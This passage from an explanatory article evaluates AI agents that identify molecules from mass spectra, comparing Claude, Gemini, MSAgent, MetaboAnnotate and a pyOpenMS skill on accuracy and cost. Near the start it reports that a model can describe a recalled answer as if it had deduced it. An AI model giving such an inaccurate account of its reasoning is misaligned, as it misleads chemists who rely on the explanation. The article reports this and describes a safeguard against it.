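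Recall is still useful, since many compounds in a blood or food sample are well known. But a model can describe a remembered answer as if it had deduced it. A chemist would then read a convincing explanation of the fragments that had little to do with how the model chose the structure.

The instructions for the runs with tools include a partial safeguard under the heading "Commit before you consult". Claude had to write down its own candidates before calling any program, and if its ranking changed, it had to say which peak or result had changed it. A chemist could ask Gemini to do the same. If theophylline already tops the first list, its place in the final report may be due more to how well known it is than to the spectrum.

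### Choosing among the structures on offer

When the right structure was among the generator's proposals, Claude ranked it first for 93–97% of the well-documented compounds and 67–95% of the undocumented ones. The second range comes from very few spectra, as these counts for the 50 undocumented compounds show:

| Generator | Right structure on its list | Generator ranked it first | Claude with the generator got it right |
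|---|---|---|---|
| FRIGID | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| MS-GPT | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| LSM-GEN | 20 | 16 | 19 |

Claude gave six correct answers with FRIGID. It chose four of them from FRIGID's list of proposed structures, and the other two weren't on the list. With the other two generators, Claude never found a correct structure outside the list.

Asher and colleagues take this re-ranking as evidence that Claude can reason about its tools' results, since it was unlikely to remember these compounds. That is plausible, but the gain over each generator is only three or four compounds. A difference that small could be due to chance in any one comparison, although re-ranking gave better results in all three.

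The gain was much larger on the well-documented half. With MS-GPT, Claude got 43 of 50 right, compared with 24 for MS-GPT alone, and 15 of Claude's correct answers were structures that MS-GPT had not proposed. Most of the advantage over MS-GPT therefore came from compounds that Claude could have known from its training.

### The cost of adding a language model

Claude with MS-GPT cost about $1.15 per spectrum at list prices, while MS-GPT alone cost about 4 cents. Each correct answer cost $2.05 with Claude, roughly 20 times the 11 cents it cost with MS-GPT alone. A study with 5,000 spectra would cost $5,750 with Claude and less than $200 without it.

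Adding MS-GPT made Claude slightly cheaper to run, because Claude generated and rejected fewer structures itself. Claude alone cost $1.27 per spectrum and $4.70 per correct answer. DeepMind similarly found that the skills reduced the number of tokens its models generated.

Over all 100 spectra, Claude added 23 correct answers to MS-GPT's 33 for about $111, or just under $5 each. Only four of the 23 were undocumented compounds. If the documented and undocumented halves cost the same per spectrum, each of those four cost about $14. That is a trivial amount for identifying an impurity that is holding up a drug, but expensive for thousands of routine signals. Asher and colleagues suggest using library and database searches for most spectra, a generator alone for most of the rest, and the agent only for the few that matter most.

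### Limits of the experiment and Matterworks' interest

The number of linked articles only roughly indicates what Claude has read. Anthropic doesn't publish its training data, and all 100 compounds have PubChem entries, so Claude may have seen some of the "undocumented" ones. The team also tested only one language model, and notes that Opus 5 isn't the strongest model at every scientific task.

The two halves may also differ chemically. All three generators did worse on undocumented compounds, by a factor of roughly two to four. They had trained on simulated spectra of PubChem structures, which included closer relatives of the well-documented compounds. Some of Claude's drop could have a similar cause, but its accuracy fell by a factor of 26, which is hard to explain without recall.

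All the authors are employees and shareholders of Matterworks, which would benefit if laboratories concluded that agents need specialist models. The company's own generator got the best result on undocumented compounds, but other researchers can't fully check that result because the generator's design hasn't been disclosed. Both public generators also raised Claude's accuracy on those compounds, so the main finding doesn't depend on the company's result.

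LSM-GEN also faced a stricter test in one respect, because the part of it that writes structures had trained on a collection without close relatives of the test molecules. For the equivalent parts of FRIGID and MS-GPT, the developers had tried to remove only the test molecules from the training data.

### What this means for Mass Spec Skills

Brunck and colleagues describe Gemini's part in Mass Spec Skills as chemical reasoning. The Matterworks results with Claude suggest that much of what looks like reasoning may be recall, at least for well-known compounds. Gemini may differ, but the same test would be easy to run on it.

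Unlike Claude in the Matterworks test, Mass Spec Skills can search PubChem. A search by formula would have returned the right structure for all 100 compounds, including the undocumented ones. The main obstacle in that test was that neither Claude nor its tools proposed the right structure, and a database search largely removes that obstacle for recorded molecules.

When the agent takes its candidates from PubChem, it has to choose from a much longer list than a generator would give it. A generator proposes structures that fit the spectrum and scores each one, whereas PubChem returns every structure with the right formula, which came to 845 in DeepMind's worked example. Claude's success in choosing from a generator's list is therefore weak evidence of how often Gemini would pick the right structure from PubChem. MS-AGG, a model trained for that task, picked the right one for about 42% of the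 Spectraverse spectra.

For a molecule that isn't in any database, Mass Spec Skills is closer to Claude without a generator. Claude's 2% result is therefore a reason not to trust a complete structure that Gemini proposes for such a molecule.

### Why 27% and under 4% are not comparable

Claude's overall score of 27% without tools looks far better than the under 4% that DeepMind reported for Gemini without web access or skills. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of compounds. Matterworks deliberately made half of its test well documented, while DeepMind used made-to-order molecules that few people have written about. If only 9% of the Matterworks compounds had been well documented, the same success rates would have given this overall score:

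0.09 × 52% + 0.91 × 2% = 6.5%

The score would have been 2% if the test had included no well-documented compounds. The undocumented half is therefore the better comparison, and the two results agree on it. One correct answer out of 50 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 11%, which is too wide to show whether Claude or Gemini is better at identifying these compounds.

Claude also received the correct formula. 杨 says only that the Gemini models couldn't reliably derive structures from peak lists, so the models may have had to find the formula first. The scoring may also have differed, because Matterworks ignored mirror-image forms and DeepMind required an exact match.

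### MSAgent and MetaboAnnotate

Other research groups have built agents with more tools than Claude had. In *MSAgent*, Li, Zhong and colleagues describe an agent with more than 50 tools that plans an analysis, combines the results and writes a report with its evidence. They tested it on spectra from two rounds of CASMI, a contest in identifying small molecules, and on a collection called CANOPUS.

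On the CASMI spectra, MSAgent raised the mean reciprocal rank by more than 10%. Each spectrum earns 1 point if the right structure ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if it ranks third, and so on, and the score is the average of these points. Moving the right structure from second to first therefore adds 50 times as much as moving it from 100th to 50th. MSAgent improved the right structure's rank or left it unchanged in 95% of cases.

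On CANOPUS, MSAgent refined structures from de novo generators and increased their Tanimoto similarity to the correct structures by more than 40% on average. An increase from 0.40 to 0.56, for instance, would give the chemist a better clue to the compound's class but still the wrong molecule.

MSAgent's confidence was also a better guide to the quality of its answers than the confidence of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, working without tools. The correlation between confidence and quality was 0.44 for MSAgent and −0.22 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o tended to be more confident when its answers were worse. A correlation of 0.44 is still only moderate. It accounts for about a fifth of the variation in quality, so a chemist shouldn't use MSAgent's confidence to decide which answers to skip checking.

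GPT-4o is a weak baseline for a 2026 agent. Part of MSAgent's advantage over it may come from a better language model or better instructions. Asher and colleagues also point out that comparing 50 tools with none can't show which tools helped. In their experiment, two of the three kinds of tool didn't help with undocumented compounds.

MetaboAnnotate, the system that combines SIRIUS, FLARE and JESTR, leaves less to a language model's judgement. One of its fixed rules is reciprocal rank fusion, which Wang and colleagues describe as adding up the inverse of each rank plus a constant:

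score = Σ 1 / (constant + rank)

In an invented example, the three programs rank theophylline 1st, 4th and 2nd and paraxanthine 2nd, 1st and 5th. With a constant of 60, theophylline scores 0.0481 and paraxanthine 0.0479, so theophylline comes first. The rule gives the same result every time, but it can't use a note that the sample is urine from a coffee drinker.

According to Asher and colleagues, MetaboAnnotate ranked the right structure first for 36.5% of the spectra from the 2016 CASMI contest and 28.2% of those from 2022. The agent ran three good programs and still got most first answers wrong. Its results aren't comparable with the Matterworks percentages, because it chose from lists of known structures and worked on different spectra.

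A third agent, which Asher and colleagues call the GNPS2 framework, recovered several metabolites that nobody had annotated before, and its developers later confirmed them experimentally. These results are stronger evidence than a benchmark score that the agent can be useful on real samples, but a few successes don't show how often it is wrong.

### K-Dense's test of a pyOpenMS skill

An agent also has to run its programs correctly. K-Dense tested this in 250 runs, some with its pyOpenMS skill and some without. In each run, a Claude model attempted one of ten tasks, such as calculating the mass of a peptide, detecting the signals in a raw data file or grouping adducts. None of the tasks involved identifying an unknown small molecule. K-Dense publishes the skill, so it had an interest in a good result, but a script graded the answers and the company has released the raw transcripts.

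K-Dense used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and repeated each job five times under each condition. For Haiku, it added a condition in which the prompt required the model to use the skill.

| Model | Skill | Successful runs | pyOpenMS errors per run | Seconds per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | none | 96% | 1.00 | 42 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | available | 100% | 0.08 | 34 |
| Haiku 4.5 | none | 74% | 3.74 | 122 |
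| Haiku 4.5 | available | 86% | 3.00 | 84 |
| Haiku 4.5 | required | 88% | 0.52 | 31 |

The fall in errors and time is more convincing than the rise in success. Sonnet gained only two successful runs out of 50. Haiku gained six successes when the skill was available, but it opened the skill in only four runs, so at least two of those successes had another cause. Requiring the skill added one more success but cut errors by more than 80%.

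The skill helped mainly on jobs that depended on recent changes to pyOpenMS, where it cut Sonnet's time from 69 seconds to 36. On routine jobs, it increased Sonnet's time from 24 seconds to 32, because Sonnet had to read instructions that the jobs didn't require.

Some failures produced no error message. The adduct-grouping function in pyOpenMS doesn't accept the usual [M+H]+ notation, and a run that uses it can finish normally without finding any adducts. One Sonnet run without the skill misused this function and returned an empty result. Another gave a doubly charged peptide an m/z of 574.26 instead of 583.27. At two charges, the difference of 9.01 corresponds to 18.02 daltons, the mass of a water molecule, so the calculation probably left out the water that makes up the two ends of a peptide chain.

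The success rates also include runs with poor results. For signal detection, K-Dense passed any run that finished and produced a plausible file, because the correct number of signals depends on the settings. Sensible settings gave about 390 signals in the test file, while the defaults gave about 8,600, most of them noise. Across the three jobs that involved this step, Haiku produced inflated lists in 13 of 15 runs without the skill and in none of the runs where it had to use the skill. A mass spectrometry agent could make a similar mistake by choosing a bad noise cutoff, and every later step would still run without an error message.

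Haiku's tendency not to open the skill matters to anyone who wants to save money by using a small model. Gemini 3.8 Flash evidently used its skills in DeepMind's test, since it could hardly have reached 97% without them. In everyday use, it is still sensible to name the skill in the request and check that the agent loaded it.

### What a language model adds to a fixed pipeline

The experiments all show that a language model does much better with specialist software than without it, but they support different views of what the model contributes. In K-Dense's test, the model turned a plain-language request into working code. A specialist could write the same ten scripts once and run them indefinitely at almost no cost, so the model mainly saved the user from learning pyOpenMS. That helps chemists who don't program, and Li and colleagues also present MSAgent as a way for non-experts to analyse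 spectra.

The evidence that a language model improves the accuracy of identifications is more mixed. Li and colleagues report better rankings, and Claude found many correct answers that the generators missed. But most of those extra answers were well-documented compounds, and a program can favor such compounds without a language model, as MetFrag does by counting papers and patents.

Software can also learn to weigh several scores, as MS-AGG does. Wang and colleagues also tried logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. On MassSpecGym's same-formula lists, it ranked the right structure first for 40.4% of spectra, more than any individual program but less than MS-AGG. Neither method uses a language model to choose, and both give the same ranking for the same inputs.

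None of these experiments compares an agent with a fixed pipeline that has exactly the same tools. Matterworks came closest, but it compared Claude plus three tools with the generator MS-GPT alone. Claude got 13 of the undocumented compounds right and MS-GPT got nine. A fairer comparison would use a short script that simulates a spectrum for each of MS-GPT's structures with GLACIER, then ranks the structures by how similar their simulated spectra are to the measured one. If the script also got 13 right, Claude would add only a readable explanation for those compounds, at about 20 times the price.
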